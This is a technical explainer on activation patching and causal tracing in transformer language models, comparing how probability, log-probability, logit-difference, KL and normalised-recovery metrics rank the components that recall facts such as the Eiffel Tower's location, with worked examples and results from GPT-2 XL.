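# Metrics for measuring how much a model component contributes to recalling a fact

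## How researchers test which parts of a model recall a fact

A language model recalls a fact when it completes a prompt with true information that the prompt does not contain. For example, given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model that recalls the fact assigns a high probability to "Paris". To find out which parts of the network are involved, researchers change the activity of one part while the model processes the prompt and measure how much the probability of "Paris" changes. The formula for this measurement is usually called a metric or score. Researchers use several, and the parts they identify can depend on which one they choose.

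Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used such measurements in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to decide where in a model to rewrite a fact, for instance so that the model would place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as whole words or pieces of words. "Tower" may be one token, while "Eiffel" may be split into several. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

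These models are transformers, the architecture behind the GPT series. A transformer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called a feedforward network.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and the ones before it, takes the weighted average of their vectors, transforms it, and adds the result to the token's own vector. This is how information about the Eiffel Tower can reach "in", the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. The heads in a layer run in parallel and independently of each other.

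An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activations of its neurons. A second matrix turns these activations back into a vector of the original length. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this output as a sum of the neurons' fixed output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation.

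Heads and MLP layers alike add to what is already there. For any one token, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

hidden state after this layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another only through it.

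After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the last token by one more matrix and gets a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

P(Paris) = exp(logit of Paris) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Rome" and 1 for "London", the exponentials would be about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and the probabilities would be 87, 12 and 2 percent (rounded). Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so a logit on its own has no absolute meaning.

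Since the last hidden state is a sum, each logit is nearly a sum too, with a term for every attention head and MLP layer. Ferrando and colleagues describe how to compute these terms without intervening on the model, a technique called direct logit attribution. However, the sum includes only outputs at the last token, "in". An MLP layer may supply a lot of information about the landmark at "Tower", but it contributes nothing to the sum directly, because attention heads in later layers have to carry its output to "in". Training a classifier to detect the fact in the activations does not show which components matter either. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that information can be present in a representation without the model using it. Researchers therefore have to change a component to learn whether it matters.

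### The three runs

Activation patching is the usual way to do so. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with the Eiffel Tower prompt:

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of all the components under study.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model runs on a spoiled version of the prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The probability of "Paris" falls, and the researcher records where it ends up.
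3. **Patched run.** The model runs on the spoiled prompt again, but at one chosen component the researcher overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run. All later computation proceeds as normal from this mixture.

If the answer "Paris" recovers in the patched run, the component carried information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum and that the answer depends on.

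The components researchers patch vary in size. Patching a hidden state replaces the entire running sum at one layer and token, while patching an MLP output replaces only one term in that sum. Restoring the last token's hidden state after the last layer fully recovers the clean answer because the logits depend only on that state. This result follows from the architecture alone, so patching earlier layers and tokens is more informative.

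The researcher repeats the patched run for every component, which takes a lot of compute. Vig and colleagues count 48 layers with 25 heads each in GPT-2 XL, the largest model of OpenAI's GPT-2 series. Patching each of its 1,200 heads and 48 MLP layers once therefore takes 1,248 runs, and patching each token separately takes many more. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies patching to models that take images and instructions and return actions, describes this amount of computation as the method's drawback. Gradient-based approximations need less compute, and researchers often use them to pick candidates for exact patching.

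### Restoring and breaking

The procedure above, called restoring or denoising, copies clean activations into a corrupted run. The reverse, called breaking or noising, copies an activation saved from "The Colosseum is in" into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and measures how far the model's score for "Paris" falls.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while breaking it tests whether it is necessary to keep the behaviour. They illustrate this with two toy circuits. In the first, component C produces the answer only when it receives the right signal from both A and B. Breaking either signal in an uncorrupted run destroys the answer, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does nothing, because the other is still wrong. In the second, C needs only one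 of the two signals. Breaking only one does nothing, because C still receives the other, but restoring either one brings the answer back. A researcher who patches one component at a time, in one direction only, will miss A and B in one of these circuits.

Real models contain something close to the either-or case. When researchers disable certain attention heads, other heads that had contributed little take over part of their role. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backup heads made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so a breaking experiment would measure only the remaining 30 percent.

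Restoring a clean activation can also mislead, because the activation includes the effects of earlier components in the clean run. If restoring an MLP layer halfway up the model recovers "Paris", the fact may come from that layer, or the layer may be passing on what earlier ones had already retrieved.

Patching also differs from ablation, an older technique that replaces an activation with zeros or with its mean over a dataset. Ablation needs no second prompt and, like breaking, shows which activations the behaviour needs. But it removes everything the activation carried. The activations on the Eiffel Tower prompt also encode that the text is English and that it states a location, so zeroing a component that handles either of these could make it look vital to recalling the fact. Patching in an activation from "The Colosseum is in" keeps both intact and changes the landmark. Zero is also an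 arbitrary choice, since nothing in the network makes it mean "no information" and the later layers may never receive it in normal use. The mean is somewhat better in this respect.

### Two ways to corrupt the prompt

Meng and colleagues corrupt the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Eiffel Tower", directly after the model looks them up. They scale the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings and leave "is in" unchanged. The noisy embeddings remain during the patched run, so any recovery must come from the restored activation. The method works on any prompt with a known subject and doesn't require a counterpart prompt. However, its results depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can still find the right answer at a noise level only slightly below the one Meng and colleagues used.

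The alternative is to replace the subject with a similar one, as in "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda call this symmetric token replacement. The new subject must have as many tokens as the old one, or the positions in the two runs will not line up. Researchers also have to find a suitable replacement for every fact, and their choice determines what the experiment can detect. Both prompts here are about the location of a landmark, so the experiment will miss a component that merely makes place names more likely, because it behaves the same in both runs. To study that component, researchers would have to vary something else. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest comparing a prompt that ends in "is in the city of" with one that ends in "is in the country of", which reveals the parts that select the attribute.

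The most important difference between the methods for choosing a score is that only the replacement prompt supplies a specific wrong answer. "The Colosseum is in" has the answer "Rome", so a researcher can measure how far a patch moves the model's prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris". Noise supplies no wrong answer because the scrambled subject doesn't name anything. Some scores need one, so a researcher using noise has to choose it separately; Zhang and Nanda reuse the answer from the replacement prompt. They also find that the two methods can identify different components even with the same score.

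### Total and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues took the reasoning behind these experiments from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. They use definitions from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which illustrates them with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease.

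The total effect of the drug is the recovery rate with it minus the rate without it, when patients take aspirin as they normally would. The indirect effect is the change in recovery when patients don't get the drug but each takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it, so any change comes through the aspirin. The direct effect is the change in recovery when patients get the drug but each takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.

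In a language model, the clean subject corresponds to the drug, the activation of one component to the aspirin, and the probability of "Paris" to recovery. The total effect is the difference in that probability between the clean and corrupted runs. The restoring run measures the indirect effect, because the subject stays corrupted while one component takes the value it would have had with a clean subject. This effect is hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but researchers can run a model on the same prompt as often as they like, under any intervention.

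In a hypothetical example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run, 0.30 when one MLP layer is restored in the corrupted run, and 0.60 when the same layer is broken in the clean run. The total effect is 0.75, and the indirect effect through the layer is 0.25. The direct effect, which bypasses the layer, is 0.60 minus 0.05, or 0.55. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.80, more than the total. Pearl's equations guarantee that they sum to the total only in linear systems, and transformers are nonlinear. In general, the loss from breaking the layer, here 0.20, equals the total effect minus the direct effect. The layer's measured contribution is therefore 0.25 from restoring and 0.20 from breaking, and both figures are correct.

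These numbers are differences, as in Meng and colleagues' work. Vig and colleagues define the same effects as proportional changes, and Pearl notes when defining the direct effect that a ratio could replace the difference. "Indirect effect" therefore refers to a comparison between runs, but papers may calculate it differently. The meaning of "total effect" also varies, since Ferrando and colleagues use it for the whole change in output from patching a single component.

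The names of the method overlap too. Causal mediation analysis is the general framework, and activation patching is the operation of overwriting activations with ones from another run. Meng and colleagues used "causal tracing" to mean restoring activations under Gaussian noise, but others have since used it for restoring in general, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives "causal tracing" and "interchange interventions" as other names for activation patching.

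### From three runs to one number

Each run produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To rank components, a researcher must reduce the probabilities from the different runs to one number per component, but the procedure doesn't specify how. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this choice can significantly change what a patching result seems to mean, especially when a researcher is still searching for the relevant components.

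Papers from 2026 still use different metrics. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies models trained on contradictory facts, subtracts the probability of an answer before the patch from its probability after. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the difference between the logits of the true answer and a chosen false one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores a patch by the fraction of the clean-corrupted gap it recovers, because the size of that gap varies widely between models. Even when two patches are compared by the probability of a single token, their ranking can depend on whether one measures the difference or the ratio. A patch that raises the probability of "Paris" from 1 to 4 percent has a smaller effect than one that raises the answer to another prompt from 40 to 50 percent if one measures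 the difference, but a larger effect if one measures the ratio.

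## Differences, ratios and logarithms compared on one set of numbers

Most scores compare the probability of the right answer before and after an intervention. In a restoring experiment, "before" is the corrupted run and "after" is the patched run. In a breaking experiment, "before" is the clean run, so a helpful component's score has the opposite sign. For a much narrower comparison, *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) takes one hidden state with and without a single neuron's contribution, and gives formulas for both the difference between the two resulting probabilities and the difference between their logarithms.

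| Score | Formula | Range | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | after − before | −before to 1 − before | probability (× 100: percentage points) |
| Probability ratio | after / before | 0 to 1 / before | none |
| Log-probability change | ln(after / before) | −∞ to −ln(before) | nats |
| Change in logit difference | (right logit − wrong logit) after, minus the same before | −∞ to ∞ | logits, equivalent to nats |
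| Normalised recovery | (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), in any score | −∞ to ∞; 0 is no recovery, 1 is full recovery | none |
| Reduction in KL divergence | D(corrupted) − D(patched) | −∞ to D(corrupted) | nats |

A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, ln. A doubling is 0.69 nats, a tenfold rise 2.30, and a halving −0.69.

Several of the limits depend on the starting probability. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.02 before the patch, it can gain up to 0.98 but lose no more than 0.02. Even a component that reduces the answer's probability to zero then scores close to zero by difference, and Zhang and Nanda warn that researchers can miss harmful components for this reason. The logarithm instead limits increases, so an answer that starts at 0.50 can gain at most 0.69 nats, however strongly a component supports it.

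The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D in the table, doesn't involve a right answer. It measures how far the probabilities in a run are from those in the clean run, over the entire vocabulary:

D(run) = sum over all tokens of clean probability × ln(clean probability / probability in the run)

D is zero if both runs give every token the same probability, and it has no upper limit. Zhang and Nanda score a patch by how much it reduces D. In that subtraction the logarithms of the clean probabilities cancel, which leaves

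D(corrupted) − D(patched) = sum over all tokens of clean probability × ln(patched probability / corrupted probability)

The KL score is therefore an average of the log-probability changes of all tokens, weighted by each token's probability in the clean run. If the clean run assigns "Paris" a probability near 1, the KL score will usually be close to the log-probability change of "Paris" alone.

Some papers use "probability difference" for another quantity. *Beyond Patching* (2026) subtracts the probability of the wrong answer from that of the right one within a single run, which gives a number between −1 and 1. This number can change by up to 2 in either direction from one run to another.

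### The logit difference as a logarithm of odds

Within one run, the softmax function divides every exponential by the same sum over the vocabulary, S. Dividing P(Paris) by P(Rome) therefore cancels S and gives the pairwise odds:

P(Paris) / P(Rome) = exp(logit of Paris − logit of Rome)

ln(P(Paris) / P(Rome)) = logit of Paris − logit of Rome

In the earlier three-token vocabulary, the logits are 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Rome" and 1 for "London". The odds of "Paris" against "Rome" are about 7.4, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 2, the difference between the two logits. If a patch raised only the logit of "London", from 1 to 6, the probability of "Paris" would drop from 87 to 26 percent. The odds would stay at 7.4 because the probability of "Rome" would fall by the same factor.

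Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) use this cancellation in *Surrogate Fidelity* to compare open models with commercial ones that they can only query. Some providers return the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, but no logits. Those few tokens aren't enough to calculate S, but subtracting one log-probability from another removes it.

The logit difference is also exactly linear in the model's normalised last hidden state. It is the dot product of that state with one fixed direction, the output vector for "Paris" minus the output vector for "Rome". A patch can change the state a great deal at right angles to this direction without changing the logit difference, while a small change along the direction can shift it substantially. A single log-probability is not linear in the state, because the softmax normalising term S depends on every logit in the vocabulary.

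Because the logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms, the change in logit difference can also be split into two parts:

change in logit difference = log-probability change of Paris − log-probability change of Rome

A patch can thus score high by suppressing "Rome" without promoting "Paris". For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at each answer separately, though they trust the logit difference more than the other scores. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does so for Qwen3-4B, reporting the recovery in logit difference and in the log-probability of each answer on 160 pairs of prompts.

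A researcher who has no particular wrong answer in mind can set the right one against everything else:

log-odds against all other tokens = ln(P / (1 − P))

If a patch raises the logit of the right answer and leaves all other logits alone, these log-odds rise by exactly the same amount.

### One patch, five recoveries

In a constructed example, a researcher restores one MLP layer on the Eiffel Tower prompt and gets these probabilities:

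| | Clean | Corrupted | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Rome | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| All other tokens | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The patch raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.18, or by a factor of 10. How much of the clean behaviour it has recovered is less clear:

| Score | Effect of the patch | Gap between clean and corrupted | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
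| Probability | 0.18 | 0.58 | 31% |
| Logit difference, Paris against Rome | 2.81 | 5.70 | 49% |
| Log-odds against all other tokens | 2.51 | 4.30 | 58% |
| Log-probability | 2.30 | 3.40 | 68% |
| KL divergence | 1.37 | 1.82 | 75% |

(The KL figures assume that the other tokens keep the same proportions among themselves in all three runs.)

The same patch on the same model gives a recovery of less than a third by one score and three quarters by another. The probability of "Paris" still has to rise by 0.40 to close the original gap of 0.58. Log probability measures ratios, and by ratio the probability has already risen tenfold, with only a threefold rise from 0.20 to 0.60 remaining. The logit difference shows less recovery than the log probability because "Rome", at 0.30, is still well above its clean level of 0.05. A statement such as "this layer restores half of the model's performance"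 therefore means little without the name of the score.

The probability ratio has no separate row because it would give the same normalised recovery as the probability difference. The patch raises the probability by 900 percent and full restoration would raise it by 2,900 percent, and 900 divided by 2,900 is again 31 percent. Both percentages are changes divided by the corrupted probability, which cancels in the normalised recovery. The two measures therefore agree on any single prompt after normalising, but logarithms still differ from them.

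Normalised recovery is negative if the patch pushes the model further from the clean answer, and above 100 percent if the patched model prefers the right answer more strongly than the clean one did. Some papers also use a different zero point. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a version that divides the logit difference after the intervention by the clean logit difference, without subtracting the corrupted one from either. Zero then means that the model has no preference between Paris and Rome, instead of that it does no better than the corrupted run. In the example, this version gives −0.41 / 2.48, or −16 percent, while the version with subtraction gives 49 percent.

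These disagreements are all about the size of the effect. They need not change the order of the components. On one prompt, every patch starts from the same corrupted run, and the probability difference, the ratio, the log-probability change and the log-odds against all other tokens all rise whenever the probability of "Paris" rises. They must therefore put the components in the same order from most helpful to most harmful. (An order by absolute size can still differ. A fall from 0.02 to 0.0001 is small beside a rise from 0.02 to 0.20 as a difference, but more than twice as large in logarithms.)

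The order can reverse in only two cases. The first is when the score involves other tokens, as the logit difference and the KL divergence do. Suppose another patch raises "Paris" only to 0.10 but lowers "Rome" to 0.02. Its change in logit difference is 4.83, compared with 2.81 for the layer that raised "Paris" to 0.20. The second is when the experiment covers several facts with different starting probabilities, as experiments normally do.

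### The same push from different starting points

Since components contribute to the logits by addition, a simple way to see what the starting probability does to a score is to imagine a component that always adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and changes no other logit. The new probability follows from the softmax formula:

after = before × e² / (1 − before + before × e²)

where e² is about 7.39. In three constructed cases this gives:

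| Before | After | Difference | Ratio | Log-probability change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.059 | 6.9 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.043 | 1.05 | 0.04 | 2 |

The component shifts the log-odds by the same amount each time. Measured as a difference in probability, its effect from a starting probability of 0.50 is more than six times its effect from 0.01 and almost nine times its effect from 0.95. The difference is largest, at 0.46, when the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The ratio falls as the starting probability rises, from almost 7.39 near zero to almost 1 near certainty. The change in log-probability is close to the change in log-odds while the answer is unlikely, but close to zero once the model is already confident.

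Only the log-odds give the component the same score in all three cases, which is the main reason researchers studying what a component writes into the residual stream prefer logits. This argument assumes that no other logit moves. Real patches change thousands of logits at once, so the change in log-odds also depends on what happens to the competing tokens. The choice of metric also depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the goal is to measure how often the model outputs "Paris", it matters that the push produces 38 more correct answers per hundred samples when the starting probability is 0.50, but only about 6 more when it is 0.01.

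### Why take the logarithm of a ratio

The ratio and its logarithm always rank two changes in the same order, but the choice between them matters when someone reverses a comparison, chains several together or takes an average.

A percentage change depends on which value is used as the base. *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1980) gives the example of two goods that cost 200 and 250 Finnish marks. The second costs 25 percent more than the first, but the first costs only 20 percent less than the second. The asymmetry can be far greater with probabilities. In the constructed patch above, going from 0.02 to 0.20 is a 900 percent increase, while going back is a 90 percent decrease. In natural logarithms, the two changes are 2.30 and −2.30.

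Percentages also fail to add up. From the corrupted to the patched run, "Paris" gains 900 percent, and from the patched to the clean run another 200 percent, yet the whole journey from 0.02 to 0.60 is a gain of 2,900 percent. The logarithms of the two steps are 2.30 and 1.10, and their sum, 3.40, is the logarithm of the thirtyfold rise. (This concerns successive steps in one probability. Whether the effects of two components add up when a researcher patches both is a separate matter.)

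Tornqvist and colleagues prove that the natural logarithm of the ratio is the only continuous measure of relative change that meets three conditions. First, the measure must not depend on the unit, so that a price rise is the same in marks and in dollars. It can then depend only on the ratio of the two values. Second, the measures of successive steps must add up to the measure of the whole change. A function H of the ratio must therefore satisfy H(p × q) = H(p) + H(q), and the only continuous functions that do so are multiples of the logarithm. Third, the measure must agree with ordinary percentages for very small changes, which fixes the multiple at 1.

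For probabilities, however, the first requirement is debatable. A probability has no units to convert and cannot exceed 1, so a researcher need not treat a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 as equal to one from 0.40 to 0.80. The plain difference is also symmetric and additive. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) constructs a family of measures with both properties, ranging from the absolute change to the logarithm of the ratio. Symmetry and additivity are good reasons to avoid percentage changes, but they don't settle the choice between differences and logarithms.

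Changes in log probability are also asymmetric. If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.50 to 0.99, its log probability rises by 0.68. The total probability of all other answers falls from 0.50 to 0.01, and its log probability falls by 3.91. A researcher would therefore report a modest effect when scoring the right answer but a large one when scoring the errors. Log-odds avoid this because the log-odds of "Paris" against all other tokens rise by 4.60, and the log-odds of those tokens against "Paris" fall by the same amount.

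### Averaging over facts

Researchers usually average a component's effect over hundreds of facts rather than report it for a single prompt, and averaging can change how the components rank. In a constructed example with two facts, the corrupted probability of the correct answer is 0.001 for one fact and 0.40 for the other. Restoring component X helps mostly with the less likely answer, while restoring component Y helps mostly with the more likely one.

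| | Component X | Component Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely answer | 0.001 to 0.010 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Likely answer | 0.40 to 0.42 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Mean probability difference | 0.0145 | 0.1005 |
| Mean log-probability change | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Mean of the two ratios | 5.53 | 1.75 |
| Geometric mean of the two ratios | 3.24 | 1.73 |
| Ratio of the mean probabilities | 1.07 | 1.50 |

Y is about seven times as important as X by mean difference, but X is about twice as important as Y by mean log-probability change. The mean change in log-odds against all other tokens is also larger for X, at 1.20 compared with 0.75 for Y.

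Y ranks first by mean difference and X by mean log-probability change, in each case almost entirely because of one fact. The fact with the likely answer supplies more than 99 percent of Y's mean difference, and the fact with the unlikely answer supplies 98 percent of X's mean log-probability change. Neither average describes what the component does across both facts. Looking at the facts separately shows that X and Y help with different ones.

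The last three rows of the table combine ratios in different ways. The mean of the ratios is the ordinary average of the factors for each fact. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n factors, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back (exp(1.18) is about 3.24). The ratio of the means divides the average probability after by the average probability before. This weights each fact's ratio by its starting probability, so the likely answer has 99.75 percent of the weight here. As a result, the ratio of the means ranks Y first, as the mean difference does, while the other two rank X first. When every component is tested with the same corrupted runs, the ratio of the means and the mean difference always give the same order, because the ratio equals the mean difference divided by the mean starting probability, plus one.

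The arithmetic mean of ratios can give contradictory results. Suppose, in another constructed example, that a patch raises the probability of one answer from 0.01 to 0.10 and lowers that of another from 0.10 to 0.01. The ratios are 10 and 0.1, and their mean is 5.05. Swapping "before" and "after" also gives 5.05, so each run appears about five times better than the other, which is impossible. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. *How not to lie with statistics*, a paper on comparing the speed of computers, argues that when benchmark results are divided by those of a reference machine, arithmetic means lead to mistaken conclusions and geometric means avoid them.

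Tiny denominators make the mean ratio even more misleading. If a patch leaves the probabilities of 99 facts unchanged and raises that of one more from 0.000001 to 0.001, the mean ratio is about 11, even though the one answer that changed is still very unlikely. The geometric mean is only 1.07, but it is still sensitive to tiny probabilities because the logarithm has no lower limit as a probability approaches zero. If the computer rounds a patched probability to zero, that single fact can make the average log ratio infinite.

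Normalised recovery is also a ratio, so the result can depend on whether one averages before or after dividing. Earlier researchers had proposed a circuit in GPT-2, a small part of the network that they held responsible for completing prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". They tested it by replacing the activations outside the circuit with averages and measuring how much of the logit difference between the two names remained. They averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing, which gave 87 percent. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, the result was substantially higher.

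Some prompts in their data had values of tens of thousands of percent. Such values would arise when the full model hardly prefers one name to the other, because the denominator is then near zero. Even the middle half of the values covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, a mismatch that neither way of averaging reveals.

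One precaution is to leave out prompts with a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, patch models that read values from bar charts, and keep only pairs of charts on which the models answer correctly for both. They don't clip their recovery values, but they check that no denominator is smaller than a millionth. As a result of the filtering, their averages describe only cases the models can solve.

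### Answers of more than one token

So far each answer has been one token, but many names and numbers take several. As *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes, the probability of a longer answer comes from the chain rule, which for three tokens reads

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2)

To compute the probability of a multi-token answer, the researcher feeds the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, even if the model would have chosen different ones. This is called teacher forcing, and it is also used in training. Taking logarithms turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum.

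Suppose, in a constructed example, that a patch raises each of the three factors from 0.1 to 0.2. The joint probability rises from 0.001 to 0.008, which is a ratio of 8, a log-probability change of 2.08 and a difference of 0.007. For a one-token answer that goes from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 0.1. The improvement at every token is the same, but the patch looks four times as effective on the longer answer when measured by the ratio, and about one-fourteenth as effective when measured by the difference. In a dataset with answers of different lengths, the mean difference would mostly reflect the short ones.

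Dividing the log-probability change by the number of tokens gives 0.69 for both answers, which removes the discrepancy. But it creates a new one when the later tokens are easy to predict, as they may be after the first token of a long country name. If a patch doubles the probability of the first token in a three-token name and the other two stay at 0.99, the change per token is only 0.23, even though recalling the fact only required raising the first token's probability.

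Scoring only the first token would avoid this, but different answers can share a first token. If a model splits numbers into digits, 41 and 45 begin with the same token, so the logit difference between them at that position is zero in every run. Niu and colleagues therefore score the complete number by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, subtracting the same sum for the answer to the altered chart, and normalising the result. By this measure, restoring the image region around the changed top of a bar recovers 78 percent of the gap in one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while restoring the unchanged body of the bar recovers 33 percent.

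For longer answers, however, the log-odds don't always equal the logit difference. S cancels at any position where the two answers have the same preceding tokens. After the answers diverge, the model processes different texts, and each has its own S. The difference between the summed log-probabilities is still the logarithm of the pairwise odds, but the answer tokens' logits alone don't determine it.

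A prompt may also have several right answers, as when either "Paris" or "France" can follow "The Eiffel Tower is in". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) discusses this for a task in which the model completes a year and any later year is correct. Logits have no fixed zero, so subtracting the summed logits of the wrong answers from those of the right ones isn't meaningful when the two groups differ in size. The paper finds using each group's mean logit unsatisfying, and instead subtracts the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. *Beyond Patching* does the same for tasks with sets of correct completions. Probabilities can be added because they share a scale. Dividing the right answers' total probability by the wrong answers' would also work, and the logarithm of this ratio would extend the logit difference to groups of tokens, since S again cancels.

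## Causal tracing in GPT models: the gain in probability

Meng and colleagues used the plain difference in probability to trace facts through GPT-2 XL, and many later studies have copied their procedure and score. Their reported scores are averages over a thousand facts, and the largest is below nine percentage points. Interpreting these scores depends on how much probability the model could lose and which facts were averaged.

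### A thousand facts in GPT-2 XL

To find facts that GPT-2 XL knows, Meng and colleagues took facts and sentence templates from CounterFact, a dataset they had built for testing edits. They had the model continue each sentence, always choosing the most likely next token. If the model gave the right answer before any other capitalised word, they used the text before the answer as a prompt. The paper's example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". They drew 1,000 of these prompts at random.

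The right answer is the model's first choice on every prompt, but its probability averages 27.0 percent. Adding noise of three standard deviations to the subject's embeddings lowers the average to 8.47 percent. Some draws of noise lower the probability more than others, so Meng and colleagues repeat the process ten times per prompt with fresh noise. They report an average total effect, the clean probability minus the corrupted one, of 18.6 percentage points.

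Meng and colleagues then restore one clean hidden state at a time, at every layer and token. The indirect effect is the resulting gain in the answer's probability, and the average indirect effect is its mean over the 1,000 prompts. Prompts differ in length, so the averages use positions that all prompts share, such as the last token of the subject and the last token of the prompt. A ten-token prompt has 480 hidden states in a 48-layer model, so the sweep takes 4,800 restored runs with ten draws of noise. They also make separate sweeps for MLP layers and attention, restoring ten neighbouring layers together because restoring a single layer's output has almost no effect.

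| Restored activations | Where the effect peaks | Average indirect effect (points) | Share of the average total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last subject token | layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs, last subject token | around layer 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, last subject token | | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs, last prompt token | around layer 32 | about 8.0 | 43% |

The shares in the last column are simple divisions by 18.6, and the 8.0 comes from the probability of 16.5 percent that the paper reports after restoring attention there. (One figure in the paper doesn't fit. Its appendix says that the best hidden state at the subject raises the probability to 15.0 percent, a gain of 6.5 points, while the 8.7 points in the main text would take it to 17.2.)

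A strong effect at the last prompt token was expected, because the model predicts the next token from that position. The new finding was the effect at the last subject token, many layers earlier. There, the effect of the MLP layers is about four times that of attention (6.6 versus 1.6), but attention has a larger effect at the end of the prompt than the MLP layers have anywhere in the table. The result at the subject token therefore doesn't show that MLP layers matter more than attention across the whole model.

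### What a few percentage points mean

The noise removed only 18.6 points of probability on average, and fully restoring the clean run would recover no more than that. Restoring the best hidden state at the subject recovers almost half of this loss, roughly doubling the average probability from 8.5 to 17.2 percent. Restoring the MLP layers recovers 6.6 points, or about a third of the loss.

The limit depends on the experiment as well as the model. An answer with a clean probability of 27 percent can lose at most 27 points, and the noise determines how many it loses. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise to one standard deviation, the total effects became so small that the indirect effects were hard to detect. Uniform noise over three standard deviations in either direction gave smaller total effects than Gaussian noise, but still large enough for tracing. An average indirect effect of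 3 points could therefore be most of the total effect in one study and a small part of it in another, so readers need to know the total as well.

Adding up the effects of several states would also be wrong. The hidden state at layer 16 is the layer 15 state plus one layer's additions, so restoring either recovers much of the same probability. A broad band of high values shows that the information stays available over many layers, not that each layer adds new information.

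The peak of the average understates the gain on individual prompts because the best layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the best hidden state at the last subject token for each prompt, the average probability rose to 19.5 percent, a gain of 11.0 points instead of 8.7. The best run of MLP layers for each prompt raised it to 23.6 percent, a gain of 15.1 points, or about four fifths of the total. These figures are somewhat too high, because picking the largest of hundreds of measurements also picks up chance variation.

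The best layer can vary with the wording of the prompt, even when the fact stays the same. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such traces, reports three prompts about the Eiffel Tower that all lead to "Paris". The best layer was 16 when the prompt said that the tower "is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 when the prompt called it the most iconic structure in the city. The decisive token can also vary. In one of Meng and colleagues' traces, the first word of "Windows Media Player" matters most for recalling the manufacturer, and the last word hardly matters.

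### Freezing the MLP layers

Restoring a hidden state shows that it carries something the answer depends on. It doesn't show what the later layers do with it. A clean state at layer 5 might already contain the fact, or it might only identify the landmark, in which case later MLP layers would have to retrieve the fact. Meng and colleagues separated these possibilities with a modified experiment:

1. They save the output of each MLP layer at the chosen token in the corrupted run.
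2. They restore a clean hidden state at that token, as before.
3. They force the MLP layers there to repeat their saved outputs, so that these layers can't respond to the restored state.
4. They compute the average indirect effect again and compare it with the ordinary one.

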